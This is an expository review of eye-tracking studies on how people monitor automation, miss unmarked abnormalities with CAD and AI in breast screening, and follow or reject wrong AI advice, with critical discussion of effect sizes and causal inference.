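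Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have studied gaze and failure detection for years, partly to improve the selection of pilots and air traffic controllers. *To look and (not) see* (Bruder, Weber and Hasse, 2016) reported that eye movements differed between people who detected an automation failure and people who missed it. In Hasse and Bruder's *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, fixation counts, total gaze durations, average fixation durations and the time to the first fixation were related to detection in different periods around the failure. This could reflect real stages of noticing and understanding a fault, but with four measures and several periods, some of the differences may be due to chance.

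*What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020), the largest of these studies, recorded 101 people as they monitored an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. When people detected a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, particularly shortly before the failure and while it was happening. The looks during a failure may be a reaction to it, but the earlier ones can't be, so they are the best evidence that looking at the right information helps people catch what an aid misses. Looking there in time may owe as much to knowledge as to diligence, though, because someone who understands the system can anticipate its next operation.

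Bruder and Hasse also report that eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6 percent of failure detections. If this is the share of all outcomes, detected and missed, that were predicted correctly, its value depends on how often people detected failures. If they detected 75 percent of them, always guessing "detected" would do almost as well, but if they detected half, the same figure would correspond to an AUC of about 0.84. If 75.6 percent is instead the share of detected failures that the model labeled correctly, its value depends on how many missed failures the model also labeled as detected. If it labeled half of them that way, the AUC would be about 0.69.

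Gaze may predict less when people work in teams. In *Eye movements and verbal communication as indicators*, Bruder, Barzantny and Schulze Kissing (2018) studied 21 three-person teams in a simulated control room. Operators who detected failures in time communicated differently from those who did not, but their eye movements differed only "to some extent". A team member can hear about a fault from a colleague without having looked at it, or look at it and not mention it.

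Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment on programmers studied missed errors in finished work. An AI agent wrote a short program for each task, and participants could inspect, test and change it before handing it over. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks, which participants were told covered only basic functionality. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Accepting the defective code has elements of both following wrong advice and missing an unflagged event, but this section includes it because the checks gave no warning.

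Smart glasses recorded the gaze of the 36 participants, who fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in 43. Across all tasks, participants made fewer fixations when they caught the defect (147 a minute, against 167 when they missed it), and their eyes made shorter jumps. But the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they caught it.

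Both results can be true. Skilled programmers may read with fewer, steadier fixations and find more defects, while an individual programmer may look around more when searching hard. But the evidence that a person's own rate rises on successful tasks is uncertain. After adjusting for time on the task, task order and repeated measurements, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.67 (95 percent interval 0.87 to 3.22).

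Fixation rate is also a poor test of the hypothesis because it does not show whether participants ever looked at the faulty line. The measurements covered the whole task, including what participants did after noticing the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Time on task was more strongly linked to success than fixation rate was (odds ratio 5.32), but it also includes this later activity.

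A visible failure did not make participants better at catching silent defects overall. They caught 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a task in which the checks failed, and 40 percent of those that came after one. Timing may matter, though. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, any extra alertness after a visible failure is short-lived.

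### Gaze recorded before the event

Studies that measure gaze only before something goes wrong avoid reverse causation, but their results are weaker and the outcomes they measure are not quite omission errors.

In *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012) tested 90 applicants for aviation jobs on a simulation of traffic flow. The applicants watched the automation run the traffic for five minutes, trying to learn its rules, and then controlled the traffic themselves for another five. Those who had directed a larger share of their fixations at the relevant areas kept the traffic closer to its targets when they took control, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.30 for fixations made during important operations and 0.33 for time spent looking at relevant areas during the first 12 seconds, when the display was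 frozen.

The gaze behaviour came before the manual control, so better control cannot have caused it. A third factor could have caused both, as the researchers acknowledge. A quick learner might spot the important parts of the display sooner and also control the traffic better. The researchers also tried several gaze measures over several phases to find useful ones, so the strongest correlations are likely to shrink in a new sample. The experiment measured skill at manual control, which a person needs after noticing a failure, but did not test whether anyone would notice one.

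*Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes a study of process industry control rooms in which Bhavsar and colleagues compared participants who managed disturbances successfully with those who did not. During normal operation, the two groups spread their gaze over the display to a similar degree. They began to differ after the system flagged the abnormality, when the successful participants concentrated on the relevant variables and moved their eyes between areas less often.

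In *Near-Perfect Automation*, by contrast, the people who succeeded moved their eyes to the center feed more often and scanned in a more complex way. The apparent conflict arises because people searching for an unannounced fault benefit from looking widely, while people correcting a known fault benefit from concentrating on a few readings. The two effects may cancel out if a researcher pools both stages.

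Ficarella and colleagues used the strictest time window. For each participant, they trained a statistical model to distinguish slow responses from fast ones using eye movements in the six seconds before the autopilot made a change. The AUC was 0.54 for the earliest two seconds, 0.58 for the middle two and 0.57 for the last two. The highest is equivalent to a d of about 0.28. The researchers excluded responses close to each person's median time, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

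The analysis also excluded trials without a response, about 10 percent of the total. Those trials were the closest the experiment came to omission errors, so the results concern how quickly people reacted to events they had noticed. Complete misses might follow stronger lapses of attention that are easier to see in eye movements. They might also occur while people are looking in the right place. In *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, 109 of the 312 failures to detect a warning were looked-but-failed-to-see errors.

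### How the effects compare

The table compares the main results. The d and AUC values are approximate, converted from the published figures by assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

| Source | Outcome | When gaze was recorded | Result | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foroughi and colleagues | Detecting two automation failures (73 people) | Scan complexity: one minute before to one minute after | Detectors looked longer and more often at the center feed | d of at least 0.5 in the sample; AUC of at least 0.64 |
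| Bruder and Hasse | Detecting irregular failures (101 people) | Around the failure, including shortly before | Detectors looked more at relevant information | 75.6 percent of detections predicted |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing silent defects (71 tasks) | Whole task | Lower fixation rate across all successful tasks; higher rate within a person | d of about 0.5 across tasks; odds ratio of 1.67 within a person |
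| Hasse and colleagues | Later manual control (90 people) | Before taking control | Better controllers had looked more at relevant areas | r from 0.21 to 0.33; AUC of about 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Ficarella and colleagues | Slow or fast responses (12 people) | Up to six seconds before the event | Eye movements weakly predicted response speed | AUC from 0.54 to 0.58 |

Most studies that measured missed events used gaze windows that include the event itself, while the studies whose windows end before the event measured other outcomes. Bruder and Hasse come closest to testing whether gaze before an event predicts missing it. They report a finding about looks shortly before a failure, but their prediction figure is not based on those looks alone.

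The gap matters in practice because a warning system can use only data from before a miss. Studies that also counted looks made after people had noticed the fault are a poor basis for expecting an effect of 0.5 or more from such a system. If the true difference between people who miss a failure and people who catch it were about 0.28, the size Ficarella and colleagues found for response speed, a single-failure experiment would need about 400 participants to detect it reliably, even if exactly half of them missed the failure.

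## Missed abnormalities in medical images when the software does not mark them

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on medical images. In breast screening, for example, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. The software leaves some cancers unmarked, so radiologists still have to search the rest of the image. A radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer may have made an omission error, but might also have missed it without the software. Researchers therefore test whether radiologists miss more of these cancers when they read images with marks than without them.

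Unlike the moving pointer in the monitoring studies, a cancer is on the mammogram from the start and stays in one place. It therefore does not suddenly attract attention, and the researcher knows where people should have looked. As in those studies, though, total dwell time is partly a result of detection, because people look longer at a cancer once they have detected it.

The usual gaze measure is coverage, the share of the image within a set distance of at least one fixation. This distance represents the useful field of view, the area around the point of gaze from which a person can pick up what the task requires. If marks cause omission errors by making people end their search early, coverage should be lower when people see marks, and the abnormalities they miss should lie in the parts of the image they skipped.

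### Experiments with older software

According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to view an image unaided before viewing it with computer-aided detection (CAD). Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) note in *Worse in real life* that several large studies found no benefit in cancer detection for practices that used early CAD systems. These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but they prompted experiments that measured both how much of an image people looked at and how many abnormalities they missed.

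Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe ran two such experiments in 2012, in which novices searched for a target hidden in visual noise. In both, novices who saw marks looked at less of the image than those who did not. In the first experiment, where the marks showed where a target might be, the novices who saw them also missed more of the unmarked targets. In the second, where the marks helped identify the target, they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

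Targets are far more common in most laboratory tasks than cancers are in screening. If 1 in 100 women screened has cancer and the software marks 90 percent of cancers, only 1 in 1,000 examinations contains an unmarked cancer. A radiologist could read hundreds of examinations without encountering one.

Drew and colleagues varied how common targets were in an artificial task modeled on breast screening. Simple marks, which only point to a location, made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, especially when targets were rare. Interactive marks, which appear only when the user asks about a spot, did not have this effect. The researchers compared each type of mark with unaided search but not with the other type, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out, so the experiment does not establish that interactive marks are better. The extra misses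 with simple marks also do not show that the people who looked at the least of the image were the ones who missed the targets.

Requiring radiologists to read an image before they see the software's marks does not guarantee a full search. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people search less thoroughly when they know that marks will follow. Fifty-two non-experts searched synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of breast cancer. The 48 whose eyes the researchers could track looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did in unaided search. The published t value of 5.48 implies an average fall of about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is a large effect.

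Even so, participants found unmarked targets about as often as they found the same targets without the software (p = 0.38). With 52 people, the comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller drop in detection. Participants could also search again once the marks appeared, which may have made up for a hasty first search.

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, used the same kind of images with interactive marks. With the software, their 42 non-experts covered 66.0 percent of the image and found 65.7 percent of the targets, compared with 65.1 and 67.3 percent without it. Neither difference was significant. People may have kept searching because they had to find something suspicious before they could query the software about it. However, the software left only four of the 40 targets unmarked, too few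 to show much about unmarked targets.

In a UK eye-tracking study of colon scans, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), software marks drew readers to polyps sooner, but readers also spent longer on the scans.

### Radiologists working with AI

Results from novices may not apply to experts, who know where cancers tend to occur and what they look like. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read examinations of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

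With the AI, coverage fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent of the breast, while time spent looking at the region of the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. The radiologists detected cancer in 785 of 900 readings with the AI and 735 of 900 without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). Despite the lower coverage, their AUC, which measures how well they told cancers from healthy breasts, rose significantly from 0.93 to 0.97.

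The radiologists found 82 percent of the cancers without the AI while covering only 11 percent of the breast. Peripheral vision and experience must have guided their eyes to suspicious places, so which areas they skipped matters more than how much they skipped. Coverage could fall by the same amount whether they skipped healthy tissue, which does no harm, or a suspicious spot that the AI failed to mark, which could mean missing a cancer.

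An average over all cancers also combines those the AI marked with any it did not mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined the unmarked cancers separately. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammogram cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

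The readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. They also made fewer fixations per second on these cases with the AI (0.44 compared with 0.47). The readers always worked without the AI first, but remembering the cases should have helped them in the second round, so familiarity probably does not explain the drop in detection.

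The two studies of experts are compatible, because an AI system can help radiologists find more cancers overall while causing them to miss some they would have found alone. For example, if the system leaves 10 percent of cancers unmarked and radiologists' detection of these falls by 32 percentage points, this lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. If detection of the marked 90 percent rises by 10 points, this raises overall detection by 9 points. The net gain is 5.8 points, close to the difference that Gommers and colleagues observed.

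The table shows how changes in looking compare with changes in misses.

| Source | Readers | Looking with the software | Misses of unmarked abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, first experiment | Novices | Lower coverage | More |
| Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, second experiment | Novices | Lower coverage | No significant change |
| Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) | 52 non-experts | Lower coverage before marks appeared | No significant change |
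| Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) | 42 non-experts | No significant change in coverage | Too few to judge |
| Gommers and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Lower coverage | Not separated from other misses |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 experienced screening readers | Slightly lower fixation rate | Many more |

### Whether less looking caused the misses

Taib and colleagues found the largest increase in misses, and their gaze data are the easiest to overinterpret. They attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Hall (2026) quotes this passage in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* also uses the eye-tracking data to explain the fall in detection.

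The data show only that fixation rate and detection both fell from one round to the next, not that the readers who looked less were the ones who missed the cancers. The drop in fixation rate was also small, about 6 percent, while the typical reader's misses roughly doubled, from four of the 14 cancers to eight or nine.

The misses could even explain the lower fixation rate. A reader who spots a possible cancer pauses to examine it, so a group that spots fewer cancers will probably make fewer such pauses. According to the passage that Hall quotes, correct AI output did not change the readers' fixations, which fits this explanation. If the AI had made them search less in general, their fixations should also have changed on cases where the AI was correct. But readers may have searched less only when they saw no marks, and the study could test that on just six healthy cases without marks.

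The fixation rate of fewer than 0.5 a second is unusually low, since people searching an image normally make several fixations a second. At about half a second each, the fixations would fill at most about a quarter of the reading time. The researchers may have counted only long pauses or only fixations in certain areas, and either choice could hide a larger change in how people searched.

A better test would compare readings of the same unmarked cancer in the same condition. The AI round produced 140 such readings, from ten readers and 14 cancers. The test would check whether readers who missed a cancer had covered its location less often than readers who found it, after adjusting for reader skill and cancer difficulty. If those who missed it had covered its location at least as often, lower coverage would be a side effect of having the AI, not the reason for the misses.

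### Never fixated, briefly fixated or dismissed

Researchers who study medical images divide misses into three types. In a search error, the reader never looks near enough to the abnormality to see it. In a recognition error, the reader fixates on it briefly but does not recognize it as suspicious. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer, often more than a second in total, but still does not report it. The last two are looked-but-failed-to-see errors in the broad sense that the reader's eyes rested on the abnormality.

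Coverage can identify only the search errors. If 30 percent of misses were search errors and readers fixated every abnormality they reported, whether a reader fixated the abnormality would predict misses with an AUC of only 0.65, because readers would have fixated the abnormality in the other 70 percent of misses, just as they did in detections. Dwell time might distinguish some of those misses from detections, but part of any improvement would come from readers looking at abnormalities they had already detected.

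How a miss is classified also depends on the field of view the researcher assumes. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* gives the example of a person who makes three fixations on an image and does not report a visible lung nodule. The miss counts as a search error if the assumed field of view is too small for any fixation to reach the nodule, and as a recognition or decision error if it is large enough. The true size varies with the task and the person, so a fixed value will misclassify some misses.

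Estimates of coverage change even more. In *Suspicious minds*, non-experts viewed images about 21 centimeters across from 73 centimeters away. The researchers assumed a field of view with a radius of 2.5 degrees, or 3.2 centimeters on the screen, so a single fixation covered about 7 percent of the image. Halving the radius would have reduced this to less than 2 percent. Gommers and colleagues also used 2.5 degrees, yet their radiologists covered 11 percent of the breast, while the non-experts in *Suspicious minds* covered about 65 percent of the synthetic images. Coverage that is normal in one task may therefore be far too low in another.

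*Sharper screening*, a summary of the study by Gommers and colleagues, reports that the numbers of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly when radiologists used AI. This is weak evidence that the AI left the pattern of errors unchanged, because the radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings without the AI and 115 with it, which leaves few cases of each error type to compare. A change that affected only unmarked cancers would be even harder to detect.

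In the experiment with interactive marks, Du-Crow and colleagues recorded what participants did after asking the software about a suspicious spot. The typical participant reported the spot 93 percent of the time when a mark appeared on a real target, 71 percent of the time when the mark was false, and 1.2 percent of the time when no mark appeared. Most of the unmarked spots were probably harmless, so rejecting them was usually right. But someone who assumes that any unmarked spot is harmless will also reject an unmarked target, even after looking straight at it. That person would make an omission error despite normal coverage.

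### Explanations other than complacency

Alberdi and colleagues studied expert mammogram readers using older CAD software. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others. It could increase errors even among readers who said they mistrusted it, so the researchers looked for causes other than complacency. Several of their proposed causes would produce different patterns in gaze data.

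One possible explanation for missing unmarked cancers is that readers require more evidence before recalling a woman when they use the software. A screening program can handle only so many recalls. If the software adds some, readers may compensate by no longer recalling women with borderline signs that it did not mark. These readers can search the whole image, find the cancer and still decide that it is not suspicious enough to justify a recall.

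This could explain much of what Taib and colleagues found. On the healthy cases in which the AI had marked something, the median share of correct decisions rose from 21 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. Readers who simply followed the marks would have made more false recalls on these cases. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would have made fewer false recalls and missed more cancers, as these readers did. Alternatively, they may have dismissed spots that would have worried them when reading alone, because the AI had not marked them or had given a low score. Both explanations are possible even if the readers looked at the images as much as they did without the AI.

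A second possibility is overload. Readers need time to examine and dismiss each false mark, and in a busy clinic that time may come out of the search for unmarked cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the same study took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Coverage would fall because readers gave the software's output too much attention, not because they trusted it too much. Lundberg and colleagues described a similar trade-off among air traffic controllers.

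Readers may also search less because they have learned from experience that an unmarked image is probably healthy. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, meaning that it is based on a reasonable use of the evidence. According to *Sharper screening*, the radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues read low-risk examinations faster with the AI and medium-to-high-risk ones more slowly. In a second experiment in *Suspicious minds*, 43 non-experts also spent less time on images with a low overall score from the software. Readers who shift their effort in this way may find more cancers in total, but they are more likely to miss one when a low score is wrong.

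The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had limited experience with AI, according to Hall, and the AI gave wrong output on 28 of the 60 cases. Long experience with a reliable aid is therefore a poor explanation for their misses. But Alberdi and colleagues note that people may leave responsibility to a tool simply because it is there, much as they put in less effort when working in a group. They found that readers were especially likely to depend on the software for cancers that were hard to detect, even if those readers did not trust it.

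Finally, marks may cause misses by drawing the eye away from unmarked cancers. *Sensitive to a T*, a set of visual search experiments, proposes this as an effect separate from relying too much on the software. A researcher could distinguish the two by comparing how often people miss unmarked cancers on images with false marks elsewhere and on images with no marks. Marks can draw the eye away only on the first kind of image, so if people also miss more cancers on the second kind than they would without the software, there must be another cause.

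These causes call for different remedies. Fewer false marks would reduce overload and distraction, but radiologists would trust the absence of a mark at least as much. Requiring them to record a decision before they see the marks would make it harder to dismiss a cancer because the software did not mark it. But Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could add to time pressure, and people may already search less thoroughly on the first pass when they know that marks will follow.

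## Following wrong advice: does checking the source data first protect?

In 2008, Bahner and colleagues published two experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, in which an aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 75 percent in the other. With about two dozen people in each experiment, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 9 to 40 percent and 54 to 87 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

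Training may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Some participants in the first had practiced with an aid that failed. In the second, half had encountered silent faults during practice, but this did not change how they treated the aid's diagnoses. The wrong diagnosis may also have been more plausible in one experiment than in the other. Neither experiment gives a good estimate of how often people follow wrong advice in general, because the rates differed by a factor of three and a half on essentially the same task.

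The researchers scored verification as the share of necessary readings that a participant opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering a repair. Someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 0.75, no matter how many irrelevant ones they opened. In a later version of the simulator, most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so skipping one could lower the score by 0.25 to 0.5.

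In the 75 percent experiment, the average checking score on the first nine faults was 60 percent. Participants who later erred had averaged 49 percent, compared with 89 percent for the others. Manzey and colleagues describe the same tendency in the other experiment.

Participants' behavior on the critical fault limits how much checking can have protected them. About 17 of the 23 followed the wrong diagnosis, and about a fifth of those, three or four people, had opened every necessary reading. Checking would look most protective if all six who rejected the diagnosis had also opened every necessary reading. Nine or ten people would then have checked fully, and at least a third of them would still have followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with all 13 or 14 who left a necessary reading unopened. The true difference may be smaller, because someone who finds one contradictory reading can reject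 the diagnosis without opening the rest.

### Mouse clicks as a stand-in for gaze

Both experiments logged clicks on hidden readings rather than eye movements. Clicks show more reliably than gaze that someone lacked the evidence, because a person who never opened a reading could not have seen it. When readings are always visible, a person might notice a needle's position out of the corner of an eye, or in a glance too short for the software to count as a fixation.

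Clicks are worse for showing that someone took the evidence in, because the log is the same whether the person studied the reading they opened, glanced at it or looked elsewhere. An eye tracker can at least show whether they looked at it.

The link between checking and errors may also be weaker when researchers measure checking by gaze rather than clicks. People may differ less in how much they check an open display, because a glance takes little effort. Random measurement error weakens the link further. If it made up half of the variance in gaze scores, a true correlation of 0.65, the size that Bahner and colleagues found with clicks, would appear as 0.46.

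Researchers have also recorded checking without eye tracking in tasks other than process control. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and the researchers measured how intensively they verified its recommendations. Participants who verified more chose more suitable applicants. This supports the idea that checking helps, although choosing well depends on more than resisting wrong advice.

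### Gaze on the advice

An eye tracker can also record how long people look at the advice itself. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether that time is related to how closely people follow the advice. They recruited 42 people and analyzed data from 35, because two left early and five moved too much for the eye tracker.

Each participant solved ten spatial puzzles. Each puzzle showed a structure of 15 colored cubes, and the participant filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or, in a harder version, from below. When practicing without the AI, people got 99 percent of the squares right for the view from above and 49 percent for the view from below. In the main task, the AI suggested an answer for the whole grid once the participant had filled in four squares, so that people would start to form their own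 answer first.

Fourteen participants had an AI that was always right. Ten had one that made a mistake in a single square on four of the ten puzzles, and 11 had one that made several mistakes on every puzzle. Nobody knew in advance how accurate their AI was.

Cao and Huang measured the share of fixation time that fell on the suggestion, rather than on the picture or the participant's own grid, and compared it with the share of squares on which the final answer matched the suggestion. Over 347 trials, the correlation was 0.19 for each type of puzzle. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in agreement, although Cao and Huang call the relationship "strong" in their abstract. For an outcome with two equally common values, it would be equivalent to an AUC of about 0.61.

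The evidence for even this weak link is less certain than the p-values (0.011 and 0.012) suggest, because the tests treated the trials as independent. Each participant contributed about five puzzles of each type and had an AI of the same quality throughout. If trials from the same person correlated at 0.5 in gaze and 0.7 in agreement, the 174 trials with the view from below would carry about as much information as 70 independent ones, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.23 to be significant.

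Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of error. For the 14 people whose AI was always right, more agreement meant a better answer. When the AI got one square wrong, someone who copied the mistake scored 100 percent agreement and someone who corrected it scored 94 percent, so a commission error barely changed the score. With the worst AI, a person who ignored it and solved every puzzle correctly would still have agreed with it on 49 percent of squares. The actual average was 55 percent, which suggests these participants copied few of its mistakes.

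Average agreement with the AI's suggestions fell from 98 percent with the best AI to 55 percent with the worst, but the share of gaze on the suggestions did not differ significantly between the groups. Evidently, people could reject many more suggestions without looking at them much less.

The gaze measure does not show whether people checked the source data, which in this task were the picture of the cubes. A larger share of time on the suggestion could mean less time on the picture or less time on the participant's own grid. Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said roughly that they solved the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the suggestion. Others may have looked at the suggestion because they were copying it square by square. In that case the gaze was part of following the advice and could not have predicted it. People who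 looked at the suggestion for longer also reported relying on it more, but not trusting it more.

### Doctors with unsafe advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while assessing six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a simulated intensive care ward. A mannequin played the patient, beside a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. The doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, then confirmed or changed the prescription. The recommendations were safe for four patients. For the other two, they were far too high or too low and could have killed a real patient. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real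 AI system.

The 19 doctors with usable gaze data made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37 percent. Fixations on explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. If those averages are per explanation, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, and most of the rest fell on the recommendation. The explanations for a given patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the doctors had little reason to study them more closely in the unsafe cases.

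In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked all 38 doctors in the simulation whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The doctors said they would in 83 percent of the 76 unsafe cases and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. More looking at the advice therefore went with more rejection, whereas in Cao and Huang's experiment it went with slightly more agreement. People may look at advice for a long time because they are adopting it or because something about it seems wrong, and the fixation count alone doesn't show which.

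The doctors looked no more at the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses before the advice appeared, so they could compare it with their own answer. For tasks like this one, gaze measurement has to include the examination before the advice, or researchers would wrongly conclude that the doctors had not investigated the advice.

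These results fit the idea that checking the source data first protects people, but every doctor examined the patient before seeing the advice. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of how many would have followed the unsafe advice if they had seen it first. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so a doctor might catch them from general medical knowledge alone but miss a subtler mistake.

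Nagendran and colleagues also tested whether fixations predicted how far each doctor moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 milliliters of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 200 would score 0.25. The researchers found no strong correlation between this score and the number of fixations, for either drug or for either kind of advice.

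The sample was too small to make much of this result. Nineteen doctors with two unsafe cases each give at most 38 observations. Even if these were independent, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.44 or more, and would probably have missed one of 0.19. If these doctors failed to stop unsafe advice as often as the full group did, they made only about six such errors. They were also less experienced; 32 percent were senior doctors, compared with 55 percent of the full group.

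Whether a doctor "followed" the advice also depends on the measure. Festor and colleagues found that the influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, although the doctors were nearly three times as likely to stop the unsafe advice. Some may have rejected an unsafe dose outright and still moved their own prescription partway toward it. A yes-or-no definition of commission errors would not capture this partial shift.

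### Gaze on the evidence against the machine

*Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, MICCAI medical imaging conference, 2024) comes closest among eye-tracking studies to measuring gaze on the decisive evidence. It concerned software that surgeons use to align a three-dimensional scan made before an operation with an X-ray taken during it. The software uses the scan to predict an outline, which it draws over the X-ray. If the outline does not match the bones, the alignment is wrong.

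Participants judged how well the two were aligned. The researchers had simulated the alignments, so they could compare each person's estimate with the true error. Participants received no recommendation to accept or reject, so the assessment error was a misjudgment of the machine's accuracy. Such a misjudgment could lead a surgeon to rely on a bad alignment, but Cho and colleagues did not test that decision.

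The gaze measure was better suited to the hypothesis than the one Cao and Huang used. The researchers divided each image into patches and gave more weight to fixations on patches where the X-ray and the outline disagreed. People who made more fixations, or longer ones, on this weighted scale judged the alignment more accurately. The coefficients were −0.219 for the number of fixations (p = 0.016) and −0.220 for their duration (p = 0.022). These are slopes on scales from 0 to 1, not correlations, so going from the least looking to the most was associated with a fall in error of about a fifth of the scale. How widely people spread their gaze over the image, and how unpredictably they moved from patch to patch, were not significantly related to error.

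The researchers recruited 22 people but excluded 12 whose eye tracking failed, often because they had shifted position or wore glasses. A result from ten people is very uncertain, even if each judges many images.

The weighting could also create part of the link between the score and accuracy. If the researchers did not rescale the weights for each image, a badly misaligned image would get a high score even when people looked at it in the usual way. If large misalignments were also easier to judge, accuracy would rise with the score whether or not looking helped.

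The way the software presented the alignment is another possible cause. Participants worked with a plain outline, an outline with circles around possible mismatches, and an outline with arrows to features that might fit better. Both kinds of hint changed how much people fixated, and earlier work by the same group suggested that people judged alignment better with some displays than with others. A helpful display could therefore both increase looking and reduce error. If so, a designer would gain more from improving the display than from monitoring the user's eyes.

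### Whether checking prevents the error

The studies so far link looking at the source data with better decisions to varying degrees, but the case, the person's suspicions and the person's skill can each affect both whether they look and how well they decide.

The most obvious problem in the experiment with doctors is that a strange dose both attracts attention and makes rejection more likely. An analysis that combined safe and unsafe cases would therefore link looking with rejection even if looking made no difference. Difficult cases can instead link looking with mistakes. Cao and Huang's participants spent 17 percent of their fixation time on the AI in the harder puzzles, compared with 13 percent in the easier ones, and still got more squares wrong. Someone who struggles with a diagnosis may likewise study the readings for a long time, fail to make sense of them and accept the aid's answer.

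Bahner and colleagues largely avoided these problems by giving all participants the same faults and measuring how much they checked on earlier ones. But a general distrust of the aid could have led some participants both to check more and to reject its advice more often.

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early wrong diagnosis from the aid lowered students' trust, slightly increased their checking and reduced later commission errors. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the early failure probably caused the reduction in errors, but increased checking may not be the only reason. Five of the 11 students who erred had opened every necessary reading, so opening more could not have helped them. The early failure may also have made students think harder about what they read, or made them more willing to overrule the aid.

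Comparing responses to right and wrong advice would help to separate checking from distrust. Suppose that people who check little accept 95 percent of right advice and 75 percent of wrong advice. If checking protects, people who check a lot should still accept about 95 percent of right advice but perhaps only 20 percent of wrong advice. If they accept only 60 percent of right advice, much of their apparent protection comes from a general reluctance to follow the aid. Researchers should therefore test whether the link between gaze and acceptance differs between right and wrong advice. Cao and Huang's correlation combines the two kinds of advice, so it cannot be used for this test.

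Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. The verification score partly measures knowledge, because a participant who has forgotten which readings matter will open the wrong ones, and would also find it hard to recognize a contradiction. The students tested by Reichenbach and colleagues checked more thoroughly than those in the 75 percent experiment and followed the wrong diagnosis far less often. This is consistent with checking being protective, but these students had already passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, so they may have checked more and erred less because they were better at the task.

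Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at as much information between alarms as the others and missed about as many silent faults. This counts against explanations based on general skill or diligence, since a generally careless or unskilled person should have done worse on both. The difference was specific to checking diagnoses, which fits the idea that checking itself matters. With only 23 students, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in general monitoring. Students who missed the first silent fault had not monitored significantly less beforehand than those who caught it, so the click records predicted who would follow the wrong diagnosis but not who would miss the silent fault.

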